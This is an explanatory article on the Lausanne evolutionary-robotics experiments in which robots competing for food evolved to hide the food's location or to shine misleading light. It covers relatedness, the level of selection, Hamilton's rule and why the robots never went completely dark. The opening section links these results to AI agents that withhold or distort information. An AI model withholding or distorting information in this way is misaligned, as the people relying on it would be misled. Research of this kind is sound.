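# Deception and information suppression in evolved robots and artificial-life populations

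## What did the robots have to do, and how did evolution shape them?

In evolutionary robotics, researchers evolve a robot's behaviour rather than programming it directly. They start with robots whose control systems are random, test them on a task, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat this for hundreds of generations. Alan Turing suggested the idea in the 1950s, arguing that adaptive machines might be too hard for a person to design and that mutation and selection could produce them instead. The first such experiments with autonomous robots came in the early 1990s, according to Floreano and Keller's (2010) review, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*.

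Between 2007 and 2012, the roboticist Dario Floreano of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and the biologist Laurent Keller of the University of Lausanne used this method, with Sara Mitri and other colleagues, to study how communication evolves. This is hard to study in animals because signals leave almost no fossils, and the most social species breed slowly and do badly in laboratories. In one line of the Lausanne experiments, robots that competed for food evolved to stop showing their rivals where the food was. The press reported the result under headlines such as Discover's *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*. The experiments also bear on whether a process that rewards only results can produce AI agents that withhold or distort information.

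### The arena and the score

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) described the basic task in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Ten robots start at random positions in a square arena, 3 m on a side. The arena contains a food source and a poison source, each 1 m from one of two opposite corners. Both glow red and are visible from anywhere in the arena, so they look the same from a distance. A disc of paper, 25 cm in radius, lies under each source, grey for food and black for poison. A robot's underside sensors can identify the source only once the robot has driven onto the paper.

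Each robot is a tracked vehicle about 12 cm across. It has a 360-degree camera, but its controller receives only the amounts of red and blue light in the image. A translucent ring around the robot's body can light up blue. Other robots therefore cannot see a robot whose ring is off, unless it blocks their view of something that glows.

A trial lasts one minute, which the simulator divides into 1,200 time steps of 50 milliseconds. At each step a robot gains one point if it is on the food disc and loses one if it is on the poison disc. Mitri (2009), in the doctoral thesis *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, divides the total by the length of the trial:

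performance = (steps at food − steps at poison) / 1,200

The score runs from −1 to 1. A robot that wanders for 20 seconds, sits on the poison for 10 and spends the last 30 on the food scores (600 − 200) / 1,200, or about 0.33. Each group goes through ten trials, and a robot's performance is its average score across them.

The researchers evolved the robots in a simulator that models the physics of the machines, because trials with real robots would have taken too long. Each generation required 1,000 minutes of trials for its 100 groups, so 500 generations in a single physical arena would have taken almost a year of continuous running. The researchers repeated the process 20 times from new random genomes. Afterwards they loaded evolved genomes into real robots and saw the same behaviour as in the simulation.

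### The controller

A very small neural network steers each robot. It multiplies each sensor reading by a weight and adds up the products to get its outputs. The 2007 version has ten inputs. Two register food and poison. Each is 1 while the robot is on the corresponding disc and shrinks by 5% at every time step after it leaves, halving in about two-thirds of a second. The other eight come from the camera. Software divides the image into four quadrants and measures the amount of red and the amount of blue in each. From 2009 the published descriptions include an eleventh input, fixed at −1, which gives the robot some default behaviour even when its sensors pick up nothing.

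Every input connects directly to each of three outputs, with no hidden layer. Two outputs set the speed and direction of the left and right tracks, and the third controls the blue light. For each output, the network computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. The light is therefore on when its weighted sum is above zero and off otherwise.

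The table shows this sum for one robot in two places. The weights and sensor values are invented, and the seven inputs not shown are zero.

| Input | Invented weight | Value on open floor | Product | Value on the food | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sensor | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Red light, front quadrant | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Blue light, left quadrant | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
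| Constant input | −0.4 | −1 | 0.40 | −1 | 0.40 |
| Sum | | | 0.60 | | −0.30 |
| Blue light | | | on | | off |

This robot keeps its light on while it travels and turns it off when it reaches the food. If only the food sensor's weight were changed, from −0.9 to −0.5, the sum on the food would be 0.10 and the light would stay on. If something pushes the robot off the disc and its other inputs stay the same, the food input fades and the light comes back on after eight time steps, or 0.4 seconds.

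The network has no memory apart from those two fading values. Its weights change only between generations, not during a robot's life, so an individual robot learns nothing.

### One generation

Each weight takes up eight bits of the robot's genome, which allows 256 values between −1 and 1. A network with ten inputs and three outputs has 30 weights, so its genome is 240 bits long. Adding the eleventh input raises this to 33 weights and 264 bits. In the first generation every bit is random, so some robots spin on the spot, others drive into walls, and a few happen to move towards red light.

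In the version of the experiment where robots compete as individuals and share their arena with strangers, a generation runs as follows.

1. The simulator puts 100 groups of ten robots through their ten trials and gives each of the 1,000 robots a score.
2. The program ranks all 1,000 robots and keeps the best 20%. The other 800 leave no descendants.
3. From these 200 the program draws pairs at random, and the same robot can appear in several pairs. With a probability of 0.05 the two genomes cross over, which means that they exchange everything beyond a randomly chosen point. One of the two resulting genomes goes forward and the program discards the other.
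4. Every bit of the new genome then has a 1% chance of mutating. That comes to between two and three mutations per genome on average.
5. When the program has 1,000 new genomes, it deals them at random into 100 new groups, and the trials begin again.

Mitri presents the 2007 experiments again in the thesis with the same results, but lists 11 inputs and a crossover probability of 0.2 instead of the 10 inputs and 0.05 given in the original article. Neither text explains the differences.

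The scoring rule contains no term for the blue light, so a robot earns nothing by signalling or by responding to another robot's signal. Producing light also uses no energy in the main experiments. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, ran a separate test that deducted 0.04 points for every time step with the light on, so a robot that kept its light on for a whole trial lost 48 of a possible 1,200. In all the other experiments, any pattern in how robots use the light has to come from its effect on feeding.

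### Why free light can still be expensive

That effect can be large because only eight robots fit around the food source, which is 20 cm across. If all ten find it, two have to wait outside or force their way in, and robots do push one another off the disc. If the ten take equal turns, each can feed for at most 80% of the remaining time, whereas a robot with few companions can stay until the trial ends.

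Robots that have not found the food have much to gain from a hint about where it is. A robot that sees only two identical red glows cannot tell which to approach, and it loses points and time if it chooses wrong. Robots crowded around the food can also hide its red glow from those further away. Blue light near the food would solve both problems for the robots still searching, but it would put those already feeding at a disadvantage.

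A robot that gives away the location of food does worse mainly because it loses its own place there. Its companions' higher scores hardly lower its rank, since selection compares it with 999 other robots and only nine of them share its arena. Floreano and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the loss would come from competition at the food. In nature, too, an animal that reveals food usually loses out through competition, even when the call or gesture itself takes little effort.

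### Cues and signals

An animal can give away information without having evolved to do so. A mouse that crosses the forest floor at night rustles the leaves, and an owl can hear it. The rustle is a cue, which is something an animal does for other reasons that happens to inform others. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) give this example in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They point out that a mouse cannot move in complete silence, but selection can still favour mice that tread differently or avoid the noisiest ground.

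A signal, by contrast, is a behaviour that evolved because of its effect on those who perceive it. Some birds act injured when a predator comes near the nest, which draws it away from their young. Mitri uses this case to show how a signal can evolve from a cue. Real injury attracts predators, and once predators reliably respond to it, a healthy bird can gain by imitating it. Starting from a cue also solves an old puzzle about the origin of communication, which is that signalling seems to have no advantage until others respond, and others have nothing to respond to until someone signals.

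The blue light can be a cue or a signal. In the first generations the robots flash at random, and the flashing has no function. Once some of them have evolved to find the food and stay there, more robots stand near the food than anywhere else, so more blue light comes from that direction. The light is then a cue, because other robots can benefit from steering towards it although no robot has evolved to call them. It becomes a signal when selection begins to act on where and when robots shine because of how the light affects other robots' behaviour.

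### Relatedness and the level of selection

Whether evolution favours sharing information depends on who receives it. Mitri and colleagues note in the 2010 article that ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls in groups of relatives than in groups of unrelated animals. Calling is risky, but relatives share many of the caller's genes, so genes that favour calling can spread through the relatives it saves. The Lausanne group could directly set this genetic overlap, called relatedness (*r*). For *r* = 1, the program made 100 new genomes instead of 1,000 and copied each ten times, so that every group consisted of clones. For *r* = 0, it mixed the robots at random. Robots in such a group may still resemble one another because the whole population shares ancestors, but they are no more alike than robots from different groups.

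The 2010 experiments used groups of eight robots and added intermediate values of *r*. In these experiments, *r* is the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group with seven clones and one outsider, the sender is a clone with probability 7/8, and the receiver is then also a clone with probability 6/7, so *r* = 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

The other condition is the level of selection. Under individual-level selection, the program took the 200 best robots, whatever group they came from. Under group-level selection, it took all the robots from the 20 groups with the highest average performance, including any that had done badly themselves. Company bonuses can create similar incentives. Salespeople have a reason to keep a good lead quiet if the bonus goes to those with the highest personal sales, but a reason to pass it on if the bonus goes to everyone in the branch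 with the best average.

The 2007 study compared four treatments, combining two values of relatedness with two levels of selection. Later studies changed parts of the design. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller departed furthest from the original in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, where they gave groups of clones two colours of light and a single food source that robots could detect only from directly above.

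| | Floreano and colleagues | Mitri and colleagues (2009) | Mitri and colleagues (2010) | Wischmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per group | 10 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Places at the food | 8 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Relatedness | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1 | 1 |
| Unit of selection | robot or group | robot | robot | robot, with better scores raising the odds |
| Colours of light | blue | blue | blue | blue and green |
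| Weights in the genome | 30 | 33 | 33 | 36 |
| Generations | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Replicates per treatment | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

When the robots in a group are clones, one that guides another to food loses nothing genetically. Unrelated robots under individual-level selection can lose by helping, but they all see the same blue light and can learn the same thing from it. The question is what happens to this shared source of information when the robots using it compete.

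## When does competition make signals misleading?

Every group in the 2007 study had more robots than places at the food, so the robots had to compete. In three of the four treatments, they still evolved to use their blue lights in ways that helped the whole group. In the fourth, where unrelated robots shared an arena and the program chose parents by their individual scores, the lights harmed the robots that responded to them.

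### Four treatments, with and without lights

To find out what the lights contributed, Floreano and colleagues also evolved populations for each treatment whose blue lights did not work. They ran 20 replicates of each version, for a total of 160 runs of 500 generations each.

The controls matter because the treatments produced different scores even without lights. Robots in all four treatments evolved to find the food, and more than half reached it within 30 seconds, but Zimmer's National Geographic article *Evolving Robotspeak* (2007) gave rounded scores ranging from 120 to 200 points. Floreano and colleagues attributed these gaps to differences in how efficiently selection works. When ten clones share an arena, their average score measures their shared genome fairly accurately because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The average of ten unrelated robots is a much less accurate measure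 of any one of them, and group-level selection then lets poor robots reproduce alongside good ones. In *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues added that unrelated robots under group-level selection were also handicapped because mating across groups and random regrouping broke up combinations of robots that had worked well together.

| Group members | Basis for choosing parents | Approximate score without lights | Change with lights |
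|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Group average | 200 | +14.1% |
| Clones | Own score | 170 | +16.7% |
| Unrelated | Group average | 120 | +7.1% |
| Unrelated | Own score | 160 | −4.7% |

The scores in the table come from Zimmer, and the percentages come from a chart in Mitri's thesis. All four changes are statistically significant. Zimmer wrote that lights gave clones under group-level selection a 14% boost and the other two cooperative treatments a smaller one, but the chart shows the largest percentage gain for clones under individual-level selection. Both sets of clones gained about 28 points.

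Robots that benefited from signalling did not always score highly. Unrelated robots under group-level selection benefited from their lights, but they performed only about as well as unrelated robots under individual-level selection, whose lights made them worse off.

### Two ways to cooperate

Clones under group-level selection evolved two conventions. The robots lit up mainly at the food in 12 of the 20 replicates and mainly at the poison in the other eight.

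Floreano and colleagues scored each population's signalling as the share of time at the food that robots spent with their lights on, minus the same share at the poison. Robots that lit up for 80% of their time at the food and 10% of their time at the poison would score 0.7. To measure the response to light, the researchers placed each robot 50 cm from a stationary robot with its light on and checked after ten time steps whether it had moved closer or further away.

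Robots' responses to blue light usually matched where their population signalled. In all 12 populations that lit up at the food, robots tended to approach blue light, and in seven of the eight that lit up at the poison, they tended to avoid it. Neither the signal nor the response is useful without the other. A light at the food helps only robots that steer towards blue, and would send the rest in the wrong direction.

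The food convention worked better, with an average score of 259.6 points compared with 197.0 for the poison convention. (Mitri's thesis reports these results as 0.43 and 0.33, which would fit the point scores divided by 600 time steps, although both texts describe trials of 1,200.) Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons: a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when robots crowding around the food block the red glow. A robot at the poison, by contrast, loses a point for every time step it stays there.

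The poison convention may have brought no benefit. Populations that used it averaged 197 points, close to the roughly 200 that the same kind of groups scored without lights, so the overall gain of 14.1% probably came from the 12 populations that lit up at the food. Even so, no population with a well-established convention switched to the other in the last 200 generations.

Both conventions also appeared in the other two cooperative treatments, but the poison signal was much weaker. Robots that lit up at the poison did so for 82.3% of their time there when they were clones under group-level selection, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual-level selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under group-level selection.

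### Lights that lead away from the food

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to emit blue light far from the food in all 20 replicates. In 17 of these, robots still tended to approach blue light, although they would have done better to avoid it or at least ignore it. Floreano and colleagues suspected that this attraction dated from an earlier stage, when most blue light came from robots gathered at the food. They called the new pattern of signalling deceptive, though whether it counts as deception depends on how one defines the term.

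Selection for high scores can leave a population with lower scores than it would have had without lights. Individual-level selection rewards robots for outscoring their rivals, and keeping the light off at the food gives a robot an advantage only until most others do the same. By then, no robot has much of an advantage, and all have lost a source of information. Robots that still follow the remaining light can then do worse than robots that have never seen any.

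### Why relatives share

The ground squirrels' alarm calls are an example of kin selection, in which genes for helping spread through relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the idea in 1964 as a simple condition, now known as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a helpful act if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to those it helps, and *r* is their relatedness. Strictly, *b* and *c* are changes in the number of offspring, but in the robots' arena points are a reasonable stand-in.

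Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot that lights up at the food loses 60 points because others push it off the disc, while its companions gain 160 points between them. Selection then favours lighting up if *r* × 160 is more than 60, where *r* is the robots' relatedness, so *r* must be above 0.375. Clones meet this condition because their *r* is 1. Unrelated robots have an *r* of 0, so they cannot meet it however much their companions gain.

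Group-level selection can favour the same act even among unrelated robots. If one robot in a group of ten loses 60 points by lighting up and the others gain a total of 160, the group's average rises by 10. If this puts the group among the best 20%, all ten robots become possible parents, and the points lost by the one that lit up no longer count against it. This is how unrelated robots could evolve cooperative signals in the 2007 study.

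No one measured *b* and *c* in the signalling experiments, so they can support Hamilton's rule only in a general way. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set both values in a different task. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items towards a white wall. One output of a robot's network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. By changing the size of the two rewards, the researchers controlled how much a robot lost by sharing and how much the others gained.

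They tested five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Sharing became common when *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots kept sharing about half of their items, as they had in the first generation. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, regards these foraging experiments as a quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule.

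### Between strangers and clones

In the 2010 experiments, Mitri and colleagues tested relatedness between the two extremes, using 30 populations at each of five levels. For a relatedness of 0.25, they made each group of eight from three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third.

They also needed a measure of how well blue light indicated the direction of the food. At each time step, the program ranked the four quadrants of a robot's camera image from the most blue light to the least, and noted which of them contained the food. It did this only for robots that had not yet reached the food and could see some blue. If *w*₁ is the share of time steps in which the food lay in the bluest quadrant, *w*₂ the share for the second bluest, and so on, then the robot's uncertainty about the food is

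*H* = −(*w*₁ ln *w*₁ + *w*₂ ln *w*₂ + *w*₃ ln *w*₃ + *w*₄ ln *w*₄)

and the reliability of the light is

*R* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4

*R* is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant and 1 if it is always in the bluest one. If the food is in the bluest quadrant 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, *R* is 0.32. *R* would also be 1 if the food were always in the quadrant with the least blue, since a robot could then find it by steering away from the light. *R* therefore measures how much a robot could learn from blue light about where the food is, but not whether moving toward the light would bring it to the food.

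Reliability increased with relatedness across the 150 populations (correlation 0.58). Relatedness accounted for only about a third of the variation in reliability, so populations with the same relatedness could end up with quite different signals. Reliability was closely linked to performance (correlation 0.84). Robots in more closely related groups spent more of their time at the food with their lights on, and less of their time elsewhere. Performance rose with relatedness up to 0.75 and then levelled off, so a single outsider among seven clones made no measurable difference to performance.

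To test whether relatedness improved performance by some means other than light, Mitri and colleagues evolved populations whose robots could emit light but could not see blue. They found no significant correlation between relatedness and performance in these populations (0.12), which suggests that relatedness had its effect through signalling.

The blind robots also provide a baseline, because selection does not act on light that no robot responds to. Among unrelated robots, the blind robots' light was a better guide to the food than the sighted robots' light, and the blind robots also scored higher. If competition had only removed the reason to help, the two kinds of light should have been about equally informative. Instead, selection among sighted robots made their light less informative than it would have been by chance.

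Hamilton's rule predicts a threshold, and Waibel and colleagues found one, but reliability in the signalling experiments rose more gradually. Mitri and colleagues explain the rise by noting that a robot's genetic gain from helping its companions is proportional to its relatedness to them. That explains why reliability rose, but not why it rose gradually. This is probably because the rule's *b* and *c* are not fixed in this arena. A robot loses little by lighting up when only two robots are feeding and a lot when the disc is full, and its light helps nobody if the others do not respond to blue. Each population would then have its own threshold, and a summary of 30 populations would show a gradual rise.

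### Why the amount of light is a poor guide

Biologists can rarely record what an animal perceives, so they often judge how reliable its signals are by counting them. This shortcut did not work well when tested on the robots. The share of time that robots spent shining did not correlate significantly with their relatedness. Two populations can shine equally often, one at the food and the other everywhere else, but moving toward the light helps a robot find food only in the first.

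The frequency of signalling had no consistent link with performance. Among clones, populations that signalled more performed better (correlation 0.88), but among unrelated robots, those that signalled more performed worse (−0.49). There was no significant link at the three intermediate levels of relatedness. By contrast, more reliable signals went with better performance at every level of relatedness above zero. At zero, there was no significant link because the light was unreliable in all 30 populations.

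Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely when they share the nest only with siblings, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls when relatives are near. Researchers take both as evidence of reliable signalling. Relatedness has opposite effects on the amount of signalling because a chick that begs loudly takes food from its nestmates, whereas a squirrel's alarm call protects its neighbours.

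In these experiments, robots lost no points for emitting light, so selection did not favor turning it off where it had no effect. Penalizing light made its frequency somewhat more informative, possibly by discouraging these pointless signals. When Mitri and colleagues deducted points for shining, the frequency of light rose with relatedness (correlation 0.48). Populations that shone more performed better at relatedness levels of 0.54 and above, but still performed worse at 0 and 0.25.

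When emitting light carried a penalty and relatedness was 0.25, reliability correlated negatively with performance (−0.35), though the correlation fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers' conclusion that reliability goes with better performance with or without the penalty is therefore slightly too strong.

Penalizing the robots for shining their lights did not remove the link between relatedness and reliability. This is consistent with the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. It holds that the burden of signaling can keep signals honest, but it requires that burden to be lighter for those who signal truthfully. A strong male, for example, can sustain a display that would exhaust a weak one. The penalty was the same for every robot and in every place, including at the food, so it gave the robots a reason to shine less but no reason to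 shine in the right place.

### What the experiments held constant

The two studies varied relatedness, the level of selection, the penalty for emitting light, and whether the robots could emit or see it. They did not vary the number of places at the food relative to the size of the group, and the whole group could never feed at once. The evidence that crowding disadvantages robots that share information is therefore indirect. If all the robots could feed without getting in each other's way, *c* would be close to zero. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would then favour neither hiding nor advertising the food among unrelated robots.

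The layout of the arena and the single colour of light also stayed the same. A robot could not aim its light at a particular companion, recognise other robots or remember their behaviour. This ruled out reciprocity and reputation, which Floreano and colleagues mention as possible reasons why people share information with non-relatives even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

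## How did the robots come to hide where the food was?

In the 2007 study, unrelated robots that competed as individuals were still drawn to blue light, although they mostly lit up when they were away from the food. To find out why, Mitri and colleagues followed such populations through all 500 generations in the 2009 study. They ran 20 replicates in which the robots' networks controlled the lights, as before, and 20 in which the lights flashed at random.

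### How a crowd becomes a cue

In the random version, each robot's light came on with a probability of 0.5 at every time step, whatever its sensors registered. Evolution could change how the robots drove and how they responded to blue light, but not when their lights came on, so the light could convey information only through the robots' positions.

The food disc covers only about 2.4% of the arena floor, so if ten robots wandered aimlessly, an average of 0.24 of them would be on it at any moment. Suppose that evolved robots spend 30% of their time there, to use an invented figure. An average of three robots are then on the disc, 12.5 times as many as before. Since every robot shines half the time, the light coming from the disc also increases 12.5 times. The robots have changed only where they drive, but a newcomer can now use their lights to find the food.

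Mitri and colleagues found that within a few generations, blue light became more concentrated at the food than in the rest of the arena, and the robots evolved to approach it. They repeated the 2007 test several times for each robot to measure its response to a stationary, lit robot. Each robot's score was the share of tests in which it moved closer minus the share in which it moved away. A robot that approaches in four of ten tests, retreats in two and does neither in the other four scores 0.2, which was also the average for the random-light populations once the attraction had evolved.

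Foragers that learn can also come to use crowds as cues to food. Chaturvedi and El-Gazzar (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, simulated foragers that harvested patches of food for themselves and could sense only their immediate surroundings. Another forager's presence was a hint that food might be close, and the foragers learned to gather. They kept gathering when the researchers removed the food, most strongly when their own reserves were low.

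In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), the agents could see one another but never their targets, so other agents were their only source of information. Agents with a short visual range did no better than blind agents searching alone, but efficiency jumped once they could see far enough. Their cues were easier to use than those of the Lausanne robots, because each agent carried a visible mark for a while after collecting a target. A Lausanne robot had no such mark and revealed the food by staying next to it.

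### How much the light gave away

To follow how much a searching robot could learn from the light, the researchers calculated an information index, *I*. The formula is the same as for reliability, *R*, in the 2010 experiments:

*I* = (*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

Here *H* is again the uncertainty about which of the four camera quadrants, ranked by blue light, contains the food, and *H*max is its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39. Like *R*, *I* runs from 0 to 1, but it includes the time steps in which a robot sees no blue light, which *R* leaves out. A light that comes on rarely but always at the food therefore has a high *R* and a low *I*. In clone populations that Mitri measured both ways, *R* averaged 0.36 and *I* averaged only 0.16. For a study of suppression, *I* is the better choice because a robot can hide the food by turning its light off as well as by shining it in the wrong places.

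When the robots controlled their own lights, *I* rose to a peak of 0.12 before it fell. That sounds like very little. But suppose the food lies in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time:

*H* = −(0.52 ln 0.52 + 3 × 0.16 ln 0.16) ≈ 1.22

*I* = (1.39 − 1.22) / 1.39 ≈ 0.12

A robot that always headed for the brightest quadrant would be going the right way about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by chance. Using the red light as well would improve its odds. If the poison is equally likely to be in any of the three quadrants without food, a robot that picks the red glow with more blue light around it will choose the food 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other combinations of percentages would also give an *I* of 0.12, and the researchers did not publish the percentages that produced the peak, so these figures only indicate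 how much a value of that size can help a robot find food.

### Going dark at the food

Robots that could control their lights began much like the others. Their initial random weights turned the lights on about half the time in every part of the arena. As their foraging improved, robots gathered at the food, and others evolved to follow the light. From then on, robots that emitted less light while feeding attracted fewer rivals, stayed at the food longer and left more descendants.

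Changing the single weight between the food sensor and the light is enough to darken a robot only at the food. The robots also came to shine less elsewhere in the arena, but the drop was greatest at the food. Within about 50 generations, they were less likely to shine at the food than at the poison or on open floor.

A robot can turn off only its own light. If eight robots are feeding and each shines half the time, four lights are on average lit, and one robot staying dark reduces that to 3.5. A robot that reaches the food first and stays dark removes the only light there. Staying dark therefore probably helped early arrivals most, and they also had the most feeding time to protect.

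As the lights dimmed, the information index fell well below its level in the random-light populations and stayed there. The average response to blue light settled at 0.06, compared with 0.2 when the lights were random. Since robots gathered at the food in both kinds of population, the difference must come from how evolution changed when and where they emitted light.

Some robots apparently hid without switching off their lights. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with artificial evolution, describes competing robots in these experiments that still lit up after finding the food, but drove behind the food source, where others could not see them. The story rests on a personal communication, with no count of how many robots did this, and the source would hide a robot only from rivals on its far side. Still, it shows an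 advantage of measuring information at the receiver's camera. A measure of emitted light alone would count a robot shining behind an obstacle as fully lit, while *I* would also reflect whether the others could see it.

### Why they never went completely dark

Selection reduced the light robots gave off at the food but did not eliminate it. After 500 generations, they still shone for about 13% of their time there and were still slightly attracted to blue light.

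Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between shining blue light and following it. While the light is a good guide to the food, robots follow it, so a robot that shines at the food soon attracts others. As more robots stop shining, the light becomes a poorer guide. Following it brings less benefit, so the attraction weakens. A robot then loses less by shining at the food, and selection against shining weakens.

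Mutation keeps reintroducing light. Eleven weights, encoded in 88 bits of the genome, control the lamp. With a 1% chance of mutation per bit, about 59% of new genomes have at least one of those bits altered, though many alterations change a weight only slightly. The amount of light levels off when selection removes as much in each generation as mutation adds.

In an invented example of how much difference the feedback can make, mutation adds 0.01 per generation to the share of time that robots emit light at the food.

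- If selection always removes half of whatever light there is, the share settles at 0.02, because half of 0.02 is 0.01.
- If selection removes half when the share is 0.5, but only a tenth when the share is 0.1, the share settles at 0.1, because a tenth of 0.1 is also 0.01.

Selection is equally strong at the start in both cases, but the second population ends up with five times as much light. Calculating the robots' optimal behaviour would not predict this, because a feeding robot does best by staying dark. Zyga (2009), in *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution*, reported Mitri's comment that evolution does not necessarily reach such an optimum. In the thesis, Mitri suggests that animal societies that punish cheats may behave in the same way. Successful policing makes cheating rare, which weakens selection for policing, so some cheating survives.

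### How good is the evidence for the feedback?

The feedback has two links. The first is that robots become less attracted to light as it becomes less informative, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Attraction kept rising in the random-light populations, where the light stayed informative. In the populations that could control their lights, attraction rose at first, then declined after the information had begun to fall.

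A more recent experiment also supports this link. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated e-pucks, small robots common in teaching and research. The robots had to find a feeding zone that they could detect only by driving over it, and each could send a one-bit signal whose direction the other perceived. When Montes-Gonzalez gave them a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped signalling. However, there was only one run with the compass, and these robots had no reason to hide anything, since the two shared a genome and the feeding zone had room for both.

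Three runs without the compass reached similar scores in different ways. In one, the signal came to refer to the food. In another, the robots did without signals, and in the third they evolved a beacon that was always on. A constant beacon carries no message, but it shows where the robot is, which can be useful for the same reason as random light in the Lausanne arena.

There is less evidence for the second link, from weaker attraction to weaker selection against light. For every generation of every replicate, Mitri and colleagues calculated how closely a robot's score was linked to how often it shone at the food. They then checked whether shining did more harm in generations with a stronger attraction to blue light. It did on average, but the correlation was only 0.13, with a standard deviation of the same size, and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 replicates.

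Even those 11 are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of the 500 generations counts as a data point, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for significance. But that threshold assumes that the generations are independent, and each inherits its genes from the one before. The two quantities might also fall together for a simpler reason. Once most robots never shine at the food, they hardly differ in how much they shine there, so shining can no longer correlate strongly with their scores, whether or not other robots respond to it.

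However, luck in the ten trials makes each generation's estimate of selection noisy, which hides part of any real relationship. The blind robots in the 2010 study help because their attraction to blue light was fixed at zero. Their light remained more informative than that of sighted robots, as one would expect if selection against light depends on other robots responding to it. A full test would fix the attraction at several intermediate levels and measure how much fitness a robot loses by emitting light at each.

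### Many dim robots and a few bright ones

Robots at the food shone less than robots elsewhere, but following the light was still useful because more robots gathered at the food.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven of ten robots are feeding, two are wandering and one is looking for food. Each feeding robot shines 10% of the time and each wandering robot 30%.

| | Robots | Share of time each shines | Average number of lights on |
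|---|---|---|---|
| At the food | 7 | 10% | 0.7 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |

The robots at the food together produce slightly more light than the two wanderers, and their light comes from one direction, while the wanderers' light may come from anywhere. If the wanderers' light is spread evenly over the searching robot's four quadrants, each quadrant gets 0.15 lights from them. The quadrant with the food then has an average of 0.85 lights and each of the others 0.15. (This ignores the robots' distances and the possibility that they block one another from view.) Blue light therefore still points to the food, even though a wandering robot is three times as likely to be shining as a feeding one.

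This explains much of the puzzle from 2007. The attraction to blue light began in the early generations, as Floreano and colleagues had suspected, but it was more than a relic because the robots could still get some information from the light.

### What happened with fewer mutations

If mutation keeps the light from disappearing, a lower mutation rate should leave less light. Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutation and crossover rates reduced 100-fold from generation 250 onwards. They kept the usual rates until then because populations with so few mutations lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging. The article gives the drop in mutation rate as 0.1 to 0.001 per locus, while the thesis gives 0.01 to 0.0001. The thesis figures match the 1% per bit that the researchers used elsewhere, and the article's may be rounded values for a whole eight-bit gene.

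The share of time that robots gave off light at the food fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Neither the information index nor the attraction to blue light changed significantly. Mitri and colleagues point out that the robots had also become better foragers, so more of them were at the food to produce light. Their measure of how concentrated the robots were there rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

The researchers do not define this measure, but they probably calculated it the same way as the concentration of light, by dividing the density at the food by the sum of the densities at the food, at the poison and elsewhere. If so, the density of robots at the food rose from about five times that of the other two areas combined to about ten times. That doubling would more than make up for a one-third drop in how often each robot emitted light.

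So mutation maintains some of the light, but perhaps not most of it. In the invented example with feedback, cutting mutation 100-fold would reduce the light tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. The robots' lights dimmed far less, possibly because rarer mutations also leave fewer differences for selection to act on, so 250 generations may not have been enough for the light to settle at its new level.

The populations may also have differed widely in ways the average doesn't show. The standard deviation was 0.24, three times the mean. If it describes the spread between replicates, as the article's methods suggest, most populations must have gone almost completely dark while one or two stayed bright. A population that has lost nearly all its genetic variety could be unable to evolve to turn its lights off.

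### Why the robots stayed so different from one another

The averages also describe few individual robots at the usual mutation rate. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 replicates. They found that 61.5% never emitted light at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. The other 27.3% did so sometimes, but no more than half the time.

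Responses to blue light varied just as widely. The average was a slight attraction of 0.05, but 36.1% of the robots showed more than twice that attraction, and 32.6% tended to move away. Some of the apparent aversion is probably due to chance. The researchers tested each robot 100 times, and a robot indifferent to blue light would score slightly below zero about as often as slightly above it.

Such variety can persist because the differences hardly affected the robots' scores. Mitri found that average performance peaked at 0.29, among robots with a mild attraction to blue light of 0.09. But no response between −0.29 and 0.37 did significantly worse, and 97.7% of robots fell within that range. Selection therefore did little to favor robots that followed blue light over those that ignored it or kept their distance.

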